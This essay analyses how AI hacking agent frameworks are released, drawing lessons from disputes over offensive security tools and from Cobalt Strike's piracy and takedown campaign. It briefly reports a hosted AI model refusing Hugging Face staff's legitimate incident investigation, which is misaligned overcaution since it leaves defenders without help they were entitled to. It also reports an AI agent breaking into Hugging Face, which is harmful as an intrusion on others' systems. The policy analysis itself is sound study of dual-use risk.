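# Release norms for AI hacking agents and what earlier disputes over attack tools teach

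## Offensive tools, agent frameworks and the ways to release them

Offensive security tools are programs for breaking into computer systems or moving through them once inside. Their authors publish or sell them for authorised testing, in which a company pays testers to attack its own network. Criminals and government hackers also get hold of these tools and use them against other people's networks. Security professionals have argued since the 1990s over whether the value for testing justifies the misuse, and they have never agreed on a rule. Some authors publish everything they write, while others sell only to customers they have checked.

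Language models have revived the dispute over releasing attack tools. An agent framework is software that lets an AI model plan steps, run tools and act on the results, and several frameworks built for hacking are free to download. Greig reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) that one of them, ARTEX, can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

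### What testers use

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and it goes further than an automated scan. Under the US federal standard, given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, testers try to duplicate what adversaries do, within set limits on time, resources and skills. A red team imitates a real attacker to see whether the organisation notices and responds. Both exercises are more useful the more closely they resemble real attacks, so a good testing tool tends to be a good attack tool as well.

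Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal version, enough to show that the flaw is real. Metasploit, a free framework that many testers learn on, gathers exploits for many flaws into one program. Other tools are used after the break-in. Mimikatz, for instance, extracts passwords and other credentials from the memory of Windows computers. A command-and-control framework lets an operator send instructions to machines already broken into and collect the results. Cobalt Strike is the best-known commercial example.

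Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, call tools of this generation determinate. Their capabilities can be listed in advance, the operator picks the target, and the operator needs some skill to interpret the output. They note that Metasploit made exploits accessible to many more people, but that its capabilities could still be listed in advance and the operator still picked the target.

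### How an agent framework works

A person states a goal, such as a report on the weaknesses of a company's test server, and sets limits on what is in scope. The framework sends the goal to a language model with a description of the available tools. The model returns a plan and a request to run one of the tools. Ordinary program code in the framework runs that tool and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to generate the next request. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the framework stops it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the cycle into eight stages, from parsing the request to checking the finished work, and says that simple agents skip several of them.

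Agent frameworks differ in how often they stop for human approval. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The same model can power systems at either end of this scale. According to *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), the vast majority of the hacking agents now available are fully autonomous. Requiring human approval protects well-meaning testers from accidents, as Happe and colleagues point out, but it would do little to prevent misuse because an attacker would simply approve the attack.

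Some frameworks connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* in November 2024. A developer puts a program or data source behind an MCP server, and any AI application with an MCP client can then use it without a custom connector. The protocol is general-purpose. Developers can also use it to build a tool-connected model, meaning a general AI model with access to outside programs for any purpose, and the choice of programs may be all that separates such a model from a hacking agent.

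An agent framework usually doesn't include a model. The user downloads program code and written instructions for a model, then supplies either a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, or an open-weight one, whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's supervision. The framework's author and the model's developer therefore make separate release decisions, and neither controls the combination.

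Users can also change the model later. Happe and colleagues stress that a newer model can sharply raise what a published framework can do, without the framework's author contributing anything or having a chance to object. Cochise, a research prototype that two of them built, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that arrived around November 2025. Anyone who weighed the risks of publishing it before then was judging a much weaker tool than users ended up with.

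### From private to open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the usual scale for describing AI releases, with six levels from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, which also separates models that outsiders can only query from models that they can fine-tune (adjust by further training). Attack tools fit a shorter scale with one added level, the vetted sale, in which a vendor sells copies only to buyers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

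| Release option | Who can use the tool | What the author can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Kept private | The author's own team | Everything, unless a copy leaks |
| Vetted sale | Buyers who passed the vendor's checks | Updates, support and renewals, but not copies that have leaked |
| Hosted service with monitoring | Anyone the operator admits, on the operator's servers | All further use, for one customer or for everyone |
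| Partial or delayed release | Chosen testers first, or the public for some components | Whatever is still unpublished |
| Full open source | Anyone | Future updates and the original download page, but not existing copies |

Limiting who gets a tool is different from being able to take it back. A hosted service can admit thousands of strangers and still cut them all off in an afternoon, while a vendor that has given copies to fifty carefully checked customers no longer controls those copies. AI governance researchers call the hosted arrangement structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Toby Shevlane. Outsiders use a capability through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access.

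The weak point of a hosted service is monitoring for misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that using a hosted model to search for software flaws is not in itself misuse, so the provider has to distinguish testers from attackers whose prompts may be much the same. The provider's mistakes can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate with a hosted Anthropic model. Happe and colleagues report that the model refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the staff turned to an open-weight model.

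In one form of partial release, academics often publish a paper about a hacking agent but hold back the code. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) counted 54 papers on such agents, of which 27 released source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. Awareness of the danger does not explain who withheld, because 19 of the papers that released material acknowledged that their work could help attackers, compared with 12 of those that withheld it.

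*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan. Developers would confine the strongest offensive agents to audited, closed environments, use them there to train agents that only detect and repair flaws, and publish the defensive agents. The plan depends on the defensive agents being hard to repurpose for attacks, which is open to doubt because an agent that can trace a flaw to its root cause already has part of what an attacker needs.

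Delay works best when something useful will happen in the meantime. With exploit code, the author can wait for the vendor to issue a patch. An agent framework doesn't target a single flaw, so, as Happe and colleagues note, there is no single vendor to warn. A delay can instead allow time for testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners examined it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. (Z.AI co-wrote the document, so this is the company's account of its own release.) Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't close it again afterwards.

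The same holds for code. An author or hosting site can delete a public project, but its forks, the independent copies others have made, remain. Withdrawal makes a tool harder to find and ends the author's maintenance of it. Losing maintenance matters for an ordinary exploit collection, which goes stale as vendors patch. An agent framework probably ages more slowly, because running it with a newer model can improve it.

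Two rows of the table apply to an agent framework at once. If an attacker runs an open framework on a hosted model, the framework's author can do nothing, but the model's developer can close the account. If the attacker has downloaded both the framework and the model, nobody can cut off access. Until recently the first case was normal, because only hosted frontier models were good enough for autonomous penetration testing, but Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small local models achieve competitive results. Closing an account hinders an attacker only to the extent that the hosted model is better than the best one they can download.

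### Four questions, and the trouble with counting misuse

Whether a release did more harm than good depends on four factors. The first is attacker uptake, meaning how many attackers use the tool, how soon after release, and for what. The second is replaceability, meaning how easily they could have had the same ability without it. The third is defender gain, meaning how much the release improves testing, detection or repair. The fourth is whether the author or anyone else can reverse the release if its effects turn out to be bad.

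Uptake gets most of the attention, because it leaves evidence. Investigators find a tool on a victim's network and name it in a report, and somebody adds up the reports. The total is a count of misuse, and it can mislead badly as a measure of harm. Take two invented tools, each a year after release:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in which attackers used the tool | 100 | 40 |
| Intrusions those attackers would have carried out with a substitute | 85 | 10 |
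| Extra intrusions because of the release | 15 | 30 |
| Intrusions that defenders prevented thanks to the release | 20 | 5 |
| Net effect on intrusions | 5 fewer | 25 more |

Tool A has two and a half times as much counted misuse, but its release left the world slightly safer. The net harm is M − S − D, where M is the counted misuse, S is the part of it that would have happened anyway, and D is the number of intrusions the release prevented. Only M comes from incident reports, and it omits intrusions that nobody detected.

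The answer also depends heavily on how many intrusions attackers would have managed with a substitute. If that number is 70 of Tool A's intrusions instead of 85, the release caused 30 extra ones, and the net effect changes from 5 fewer intrusions to 10 more. Nobody observes S directly. The best evidence on it comes from displacement, the movement of attackers to another tool when one becomes harder to use. D is also hard to measure, because defenders would have tested with something else without the release, and only the improvement over that counts. Counting intrusions also leaves out how much damage each one does and who suffers it. A better tool may make an attack that would have happened anyway faster and more damaging, and a release that helps a bank's red team may hurt a hospital.

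Subtracting S corresponds to the idea of marginal risk in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step method for analysing it, which covers the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the defences that exist without them, the evidence of added risk, how easy that risk is to defend against, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concede that the method offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, which is roughly the purpose of D in the example above.

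*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark that tests how well language models hack, justified releasing its code partly by arguing that related projects had already released theirs, so any added risk would be minimal. That is a fair argument for a single release, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten frameworks appear one after another and each adds five intrusions a year. Each developer can truthfully call the increase small, but together they add fifty. The *International AI Safety Report* warned of this effect and recommended that companies or regulators first set a level of risk they will tolerate, then measure each increase against it.

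Another of the Cybench team's reasons was that agents in 2024 could not complete difficult security tasks. Kapoor and colleagues similarly concluded that year that open models added little marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it. They added that this assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Such estimates need redoing with each generation of models, but after an open release the author can no longer act on a new estimate.

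## The dispute over open-source attack tools and the 2020 count of their misuse

Empire is a free framework for controlling Windows, Linux and Mac computers after a break-in. In late 2019 its maintainers predicted that government hackers, malware authors and red teams would all keep using it. Richard Bejtlich, a strategist at the network security company Corelight, quoted the prediction on Twitter and asked why they were updating it, then. Amit Serper answered that red teams exist to make defenders better, and that government hackers who stopped using Empire would build something unknown. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, had been about to say the same but became less sure after reading a blog post by Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security firm FireEye. Thompson objected to putting red teams' tools on the open internet, though not to red teams themselves.

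People had argued about this for years. In 2016, Kaspersky noticed that attackers were turning to free security tools instead of writing or buying their own, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Increasingly Abuse Open Source Security Tools*. Thompson brought his employer's data on real breaches to the dispute. daniel-infosec's *Adding to the Dialogue*, a long defence of his position, recounts that Thompson's examples included APT33, a hacking group that used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz.

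### What a free tool saves an attacker

For a decade the security industry had been trying to make intrusions harder. Intruders used to spend effort writing tools. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich complained that penetration testers and researchers now do that work, and that most intruders just run the tools that testers and researchers publish.

Serper answered that attackers who can't download a tool will write one. daniel-infosec thought this was the best argument on the other side and agreed that criminals would write their own tools, but argued that they have limited resources, and whatever they spent on development they could not spend on anything else. If the extra work would have kept some of them out or slowed them down, then the release caused some harm even though a substitute was possible. Neither side had an estimate of the resources this work would take.

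It is hard to tell whether releasing a tool helped the most capable groups. Investigators often find these groups using public tools, but Bejtlich conceded that nobody can be sure whether a group set aside its own tool or never had one.

Attackers can carry out some steps of an attack with software already on the victim's computer. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and Schneider (2020), in *Investigating the Ecosystem of Offensive Information Security Tools*, sorted well-known testing tools by the fourteen phases of an attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Reconnaissance had the most tools. The phase in which an attacker runs malicious code had no dedicated tool, because the target's own software usually suffices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes both criminals and spies still abusing built-in functions and legitimate tools, partly because this makes them harder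 to detect. Withholding a hacking tool would hinder them little at those steps, but more where one program does many jobs. Duque Anton and colleagues found Metasploit, for example, useful in nine of the fourteen phases.

Serper was talking about government hackers, who can afford to develop their own tools. Bejtlich worried at least as much about everyone else. Elite groups are few and do not attack the whole internet, whereas a public release gives the same capability to the least skilled criminals, who may attack anybody. A release may therefore help a ransomware gang a good deal even if it adds nothing to what the top groups can do. The critics' case is more convincing for these less skilled attackers than for the spies in many of the examples.

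Bejtlich also argued that public tools hide who is responsible for an attack. Finding a program on a network helps identify the attacker if only one group uses it, but Metasploit has too many users for that. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), the espionage group Turla had taken advantage of this for two years by using Metasploit for the first stage of its infections, so that a failed attempt would leave only generic traces. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a blog post written in reply to Thompson, grants the point and says that defenders will have to use other evidence.

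### What defenders gain

The same post argues that free tools let newcomers learn and let companies of any size check their own networks for weaknesses. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019) collects the arguments for and against four policies, from leaving the choice to tool authors to punishing distribution by law. One argument is that testers without realistic tools could not show their clients the true risk. Miessler makes a similar point about security teams, who may not take a threat seriously until a red team has beaten them. scriptjunkie also lists the argument that people without money or connections can build a career by studying public code and releasing their own.

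Thompson's supporters could accept nearly all of this and still say that testers don't need to share their tools with the whole world. It is harder for them to explain away a permanent fix that follows a public release. The usual example is Mimikatz, which Benjamin Delpy began developing in 2007 and released publicly as version 1.0 in 2011, according to Red Canary's *Mimikatz*. It became a staple of government-backed intrusions almost at once, as Patrick Fussell, IBM's head of attack simulation, recalls in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. But scriptjunkie credits it with pushing Microsoft to strengthen credential protection in Windows, first through protected processes and later through a feature called Credential Guard. On this view, defences against a whole class of attacks tend to arrive only after somebody has published a working example.

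That is a large gain if the causal claim is right. Unlike most of the other claimed gains, a protection built into Windows can reach a company that has never hired a security specialist. But the protection took years to arrive, and Mimikatz was still in common use among attackers and testers more than a decade after its release.

Most other gains depend on the targeted organisation taking action. According to the reply to Thompson, popular tools are easy to detect, so an attacker who downloads one is more likely to be caught. daniel-infosec doubted that this helps most organisations, which in the blogger's experience barely manage basic compliance. The blogger guessed that fewer than a quarter could respond quickly to a new tool and called for a survey to find out. Bejtlich cited a 2018 study by the research firm Gartner, which found that 35% of 3,160 organisations with a chief information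 officer had no cybersecurity staff.

Even organisations that pay for red teams may learn less than they should. Hilt and Zahravi, in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, cite the security expert Florian Roth's complaint that in many exercises people celebrate the break-in but do little to improve detection, so the next team gets in again. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how much defenders gain.

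### The comparison with gun control

Miessler asked how someone could support both gun control and the publication of attack tools. He answered that a weapon's effect depends on where it ends up. Allowing people to carry guns might deter robbers who now count on their victims being unarmed, but as the number of guns grows, accidents and drunken shootings at some point outweigh the deterrence. He suggested that people start objecting at a threshold, which may be the number of weapons in circulation, their power, or the lack of any defence against them.

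Miessler proposed judging attack tools by whether defenders can learn from them. In his view, a release helped if a company could improve something after reading about a technique, or after losing to a red team that used it. He thought this could fail if the tools were so good that any new defence was useless against the next attack, or if most of the victims had no security team to learn from them. He leaned "heavily" towards more release wherever learning was possible, and was willing to discuss controls where it was not.

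The test is more useful than the comparison it came from, but it gives no way to weigh some defenders' gains against other defenders' losses. Miessler acknowledged the staffing problem and said he couldn't really disagree with Bejtlich about it. He also said the whole question depended on data, which neither camp had.

### Keeping tools among professionals

One alternative to public release is to share tools only with people who have earned access. The blogger daniel-infosec compared this to medicine, where anyone can buy some drugs over the counter but others require a prescription from a qualified doctor. Opponents called the idea gatekeeping. daniel-infosec accepted the word and defended the practice, arguing that mistakes in security work can be as serious as those in medicine or law, yet anyone can set up as a penetration tester.

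The practical objection is that restricted tools leak. The reply to Thompson cites Cobalt Strike, whose vendor checked its buyers and still saw pirated copies spread, and the US National Security Agency, which lost part of its toolkit to a group called the Shadow Brokers. In December 2020, a year after the dispute began, Thompson's employer, FireEye, disclosed that a state-backed intruder had stolen its private red-team tools, and it published signatures to help others detect them (Bassill, *FireEye and the red-team tools*). The testing company Bishop Fox reviewed the material and concluded on its *Offensive Security Blog* that the stolen tools were mostly open source. The theft therefore supports the objection about leaks, but the thieves probably gained less than it first seemed. Bishop Fox's finding also suggests that a private collection can draw heavily on public releases.

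Restriction also requires someone to decide which programs count as offensive. scriptjunkie notes that antivirus software needs some of the same concealment methods as malware, and that an author could get around a rule based on labels by renaming the tool. Bejtlich agreed that the line is hard to draw. He saw no point in asking researchers to keep their work private, and asked only that they publish detection and mitigation advice with each tool. Many supporters of open release could accept that request, which is much smaller than his remarks about Empire implied.

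In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) preferred to judge each release separately. He listed questions for a tool's author to ask first, such as whether an attacker of average skill could manage without the tool, whether users have had time to install a patch, and whether users could tell they were vulnerable if no tool existed. The questions are sensible, but the author can only guess at the answers. Caudill had once published details of a flaw in a piece of ransomware, which could help victims recover their files but could also help the criminals repair their program. Years later he still wasn't sure he had done the right thing.

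### Litvak's map

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, wrote in *VB2020* (2020), a summary of his study, that very little evidence supported either side. He set out to record which attackers had adopted which open-source tools. Other companies' reports would not have been enough, because many offensive projects are libraries, code that a malware author builds into a larger program, and analysts seldom notice or name them.

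Litvak therefore searched for the code itself. He compiled each library with a range of compilers and settings, since the same source code can produce different machine code, and extracted patterns of instructions that stayed recognisable. He then looked for those patterns in Intezer's malware collection, which holds millions of samples according to *The OST map*. Thousands of samples had labels from published reports that tied them to a known group. Matching code works better than matching text because malware authors can easily delete a telltale phrase, and Litvak (2020) reports in *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* that he had seen some of them do so.

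For tools written as scripts, he relied on existing reports. The Daily Swig gives 80 projects checked by code matching and 29 script-based tools added from reports, which makes 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129. The map was open to additions, which may explain the difference.

| Kind of tool | What Litvak found |
|---|---|
| Memory injection libraries, which run code inside another program's memory | One of the two most adopted kinds, led by ReflectiveDllInjection and then MemoryModule |
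| Remote access tools, which control a machine from a distance | The other most adopted kind, led by Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar |
| Tools for moving from one machine to others | Mimikatz dominated |
| Tools for getting past Windows' administrator prompt | UACME dominated, though Asian groups seemed to prefer Win7Elevate |
| Credential-stealing tools | Not popular |
| Tools whose features take a deeper understanding to use | Rarely adopted |

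(Mimikatz extracts credentials too, but Litvak counted it among the tools for moving between machines.)

Both ordinary criminals and governments adopted the tools. One variant of the leading injection library turned up in malware from Lazarus, Winnti, Trickbot, Ramsay and DarkHotel, a list that includes both state-linked spying and organised crime. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he saw three levels of skill. The least skilled groups pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating text. The middle level, mostly criminals, adapted open-source tools to their own needs. The most sophisticated users, often but not always state-backed, built public code into their own toolsets or used public frameworks sparingly. He thought criminals had the stronger motive to use free code because they have less money than governments. This fits the critics' argument about development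 costs, but it is Litvak's interpretation of the map, and he didn't measure costs.

Litvak believed that attackers ignored the open-source credential stealers because underground forums already offered better ones. If so, releasing the open-source versions added little to what criminals could do. A tool's popularity, however, doesn't prove that its release added much. Many groups used Empire, but the map can't show whether they would otherwise have bought something similar on a forum, written it themselves, or given up.

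The map links groups to tools and does not count intrusions, so a gang that used Mimikatz once and a gang that used it against a thousand companies each contribute one link. It includes only malware that somebody caught, and links to particular groups also depend on somebody having attributed the malware. Careless attackers are therefore probably overrepresented. Litvak collected malware, so he had no count of the testers who used the same tools legitimately. Asked about the ethics of release, he told The Daily Swig that there was still no hard data on the benefits. He did have doubts about command-and-control frameworks and remote access tools, because attackers use them more than other kinds and each one provides most of what an intrusion needs.

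Litvak also reviewed thousands of reports by security companies, dating back to 2015, and found that references to open-source offensive tools were steadily rising. He concluded that the tools were being used more, which is a likely explanation. But references would also rise if companies published more reports or got better at recognising the tools.

The study did produce one clear gain for defenders. Few legitimate programs contain memory injection code, so a pattern that identifies a popular injection library can expose previously unseen malware. In June 2020 Intezer searched for MemoryModule and found many samples of Lazarus malware that had gone almost undetected. This supports the claim that shared tools make attackers easier to spot, at least for a specialist company with a huge malware collection. Even then, the patterns need care, because Litvak's first one for MemoryModule also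 matched unrelated programs and he had to narrow it.

### Ease of use

Litvak found that attackers rarely adopted tools that were hard to use, even when the tools had obvious offensive value. According to ZDNet, he therefore advised tool authors to make their code more complex to deter attackers or, if they can't, to leave unusual values in it so that defenders can recognise it. His example of the second approach is Mimikatz, which can generate login tickets that last ten years by default, far longer than normal.

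The finding is plausible, but it is a correlation across tools that differ in many ways. A complicated tool may also be less well known, or do something that few attackers need. Other evidence supports the finding but is not conclusive. Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' servers, listed graphical interfaces among the reasons for the popularity of Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Litvak's remark about frameworks that include everything also suggests that attackers value convenience as well as power.

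Deliberate complexity puts off the students and small security teams that many authors say they publish to help, and since the code is open, anybody can release a simpler fork. It also depends on skill remaining scarce, which Fussell doubts now that AI models can help a novice use published techniques. Unusual values burden honest users less, since they can be ignored. An attacker who understands the code can change the values, but the groups at the bottom of Litvak's scale often failed to remove even plain text that gave them away.

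### Counts since 2020

Recorded Future's annual reports count the servers from which attackers control infected machines. In 2020 the company found more than 10,000, across at least 80 families of malware. TechRadar reported that Cobalt Strike accounted for 1,441 and Metasploit for 1,122, together about a quarter of the total. Cobalt Strike, the most common, was a commercial product with restricted sales, while Metasploit was free to anyone. A server count indicates the scale of use better than Litvak's map does, but one server may control a single machine or thousands, and a tester's server can look much like a criminal's.

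The ranking has changed little since. In 2023 open-source and widely sold malware still led in server numbers, and Cobalt Strike was the top command-and-control framework "by a wide margin" (Recorded Future, 2024). Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that Cobalt Strike still dominated, and the company's *2025 Year in Review* ranks it first again, but with a smaller share of detected servers. The smaller share is weak evidence that other tools are replacing it, because Recorded Future expanded its detection during the year, and tracking more tools reduces each one's share even if nobody stops using it.

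Some of the free tools on Litvak's map have lasted just as well. Quasar was one of his three leading remote access tools in 2020, and Recorded Future named it as one of the two leaders in both 2024 and 2025. Duque Anton and colleagues listed Empire as no longer maintained in late 2020, although somebody had been updating a version of it when Bejtlich complained a year earlier. Hilt and Zahravi later included Empire and Mimikatz in a table of open-source tools used by state-backed groups. The table is a set of examples, so it shows that these groups continued to use the tools but not how much.

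None of these counts includes the intrusions that public tools helped to prevent, and opinion among testers has shifted independently of them. Fussell used to think that sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm, as long as authors considered their audience. He doubts that this will remain true, because public research now also becomes training data for AI models. He expects the most advanced work to move into invitation-only groups, and already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the full code. He says this shift would make it harder for newcomers to enter the field, and that security companies that build detection from public research would have to find private partners.

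## Cobalt Strike's vetted sales, pirated copies and takedown campaign

Cobalt Strike topped Recorded Future's server counts even though its vendor sells it only to vetted customers. The tool dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra has owned it since 2020. It is probably the best-documented test of whether a vendor can supply an attack tool to professionals while keeping it from criminals.

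### How the sale works and how copies escaped

Red teams mostly use Cobalt Strike in exercises that assume an intruder is already inside the network. It works through a small agent that it installs on each machine. Bob Erdman, who works on research and development at Fortra, explained in TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse* that the company's licence allows lawful penetration testing and red teaming but forbids use by the military, police or intelligence services. Buyers must also pass Fortra's vetting and comply with export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023).

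Fortra can also trace copies through a watermark, a number tied to the customer's licence that Cobalt Strike writes into the agents it produces. When an agent turns up in a real attack, the watermark may identify the customer whose copy leaked, although a pirated copy can carry a false one. Fortra has its sales records too, and Erdman says the company can quickly tell whether a server on the internet belongs to a customer running a test or to a malicious user.

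Criminals still pirated Cobalt Strike. They stole older versions and "cracked" them, altering them to run without a valid licence. Criminals then got copies from illegal marketplaces, as The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes, or from Telegram, Twitter and file-hosting sites. Fortra sent these sites copyright complaints, but Erdman recalls that for every two Telegram channels it closed, three Twitter feeds would appear. The company also made newer versions harder to pirate by blocking the methods that had worked on old ones, but it couldn't switch off the copies already in circulation.

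It is hard to tell how much the vetting hindered attackers. By 2023 Microsoft had seen cracked copies used by ransomware gangs and by groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran. Erdman says the abuse became much more common as ransomware gangs started renting their software to affiliates. Recorded Future attributes the tool's lasting popularity partly to its ease of use, attackers' familiarity with it and leaked source code that has been available for years. Vetting may have kept the newest version from some criminals, but older versions were good enough for serious attacks.

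### The attack on Ireland's health service

In 2021, hackers used a cracked, outdated copy of Cobalt Strike to attack Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, an organisation of over 100,000 people. They got into its network through the computer of an employee who fell for a phishing email with a malicious spreadsheet. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* recounts that they spent weeks moving from hospital to hospital, opening private files and infecting thousands of computers and servers. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system. The service had to go offline, which endangered thousands of patients.

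The attackers got in through a phishing email, so Cobalt Strike mattered for what they did afterwards. A gang that could spend weeks inside a national health service could probably have managed with another framework, perhaps more slowly. Erdman explains the tool's appeal by saying that "the heavy lifting is being done by somebody else". Critics had complained that free tools save criminals work, and pirated copies of Cobalt Strike did the same, although honest customers paid for it.

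Microsoft also links ransomware families associated with cracked Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. That figure doesn't establish that every attacker used Cobalt Strike, or that the attacks would have failed without it. Microsoft's other figure, about 1.5 million devices in two years, counts machines that hackers tried to infect using cracked copies. Even so, attackers clearly used the tool on a large scale, and some of the victims were hospitals that had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy.

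### The court order, the notices and Operation Morpheus

Fortra's copyright complaints had targeted the places where people shared the program, but the campaign that began in 2023 targeted the servers that ran it. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit was already pursuing malicious use of such tools and approached Fortra about combining their efforts. The unit's lawyers wanted to base a case on intellectual property, which would let the companies use the civil courts. Erdman says these are much faster than the criminal courts.

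Fortra owned Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft could argue that the criminals' versions abused its own code too. The third plaintiff was Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. Its role was to show the court that the piracy had hurt people outside the two companies and that the case was about more than unpaid licences.

On 31 March 2023, the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York authorized the three to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure. They could then notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which would help take servers offline. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to recover and planned from the start to act repeatedly.

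The partners then automated the work. When one of them finds a Cobalt Strike server, Fortra checks whether it belongs to a customer. If it doesn't, the company hosting the server receives notices until the server goes offline. Fortra also watches for its return. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the average time from detection to takedown was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The partners had also seized more than 200 domain names and "sinkholed" them, redirecting their traffic so that it no longer reached the criminals. Erdman says that traffic has also provided useful intelligence.

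Police forces ran their own operation, Morpheus, led by the UK's National Crime Agency. It began in 2021, and Computing's *Cobalt Strike servers disrupted in major cybercrime operation* reports that law enforcement shared more than 730 pieces of intelligence over three years, with nearly 1.2 million technical traces of attacks. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024) describes how the operation led up to a week of action against older, unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike from 24 to 28 June 2024. The National Crime Agency counted 690 malicious instances at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those instances were offline by the end of the week.

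That is 86% in five days, which suggests that most hosting companies will act when police and a software owner ask them to. But *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), from Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, counted 3,348 servers running Cobalt Strike in the first half of that year, about five times as many as Morpheus targeted. Some of those had presumably gone offline before June, so Morpheus probably targeted more than a fifth of the servers running at the time.

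### Testing the 80% figure

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. It did not publish the underlying counts or a method. The Record's headline reported an 80% fall in malicious use, which is a stronger claim.

Erdman describes the figure more narrowly. He told TechTarget that it covers the systems Fortra and its partners can observe from day to day, and ITPro also reports it as a daily measure. It is therefore a count of servers running at a given time, made by the organisations running the campaign.

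Spamhaus counts the servers it identifies over a longer period. Its count is separate from Fortra's, but Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors* lists Spamhaus among the private partners in Morpheus, so it had no obvious reason to play down the campaign's success. The table gives Spamhaus' totals for Cobalt Strike and two free, open-source frameworks that do a similar job. The first row combines two quarters, from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2023* (2023) and *Botnet Threat Update Q3 2023* (2023).

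| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | 4,683 | 617 | 98 (second quarter only) |
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 |

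The Cobalt Strike total fell by 12% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, roughly the period of Fortra's claim. The largest fall between any two half-years in that period was 41%.

The timing doesn't fit the campaign's main events well either. Spamhaus found 2,182 Cobalt Strike servers in the quarter before the court order and about 2,500 in each of the next two, and it found more in the second half of 2023 than in the first. The 41% fall came in the first half of 2024, too early for Morpheus to have had much effect, though the notices sent under the court order may have contributed. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) reported a 12% rise in the half-year after Morpheus, and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) recorded another rise of 10% in the half-year when Fortra announced its success.

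Other trackers also saw a decline, but none reported one close to 80%. Bridewell, a British security company, noted a decrease in Cobalt Strike servers during 2024 without giving its size. Recorded Future reported that Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because of a "slight decline" in detections. Recorded Future's data are a weak test of Fortra's figure because they cover only the end of Fortra's period and include servers that licensed testers run.

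Fortra and Spamhaus could both be right, because they measure different things. The number of servers running at any moment equals the number set up each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. Suppose criminals set up 20 servers a day and each lasts 35 days, so 700 are running at once. If hosts start removing servers after 7 days, only 140 will be running, a fall of 80%. But criminals will still be setting up 20 a day, so a tracker that counts servers over six months will find as many as before.

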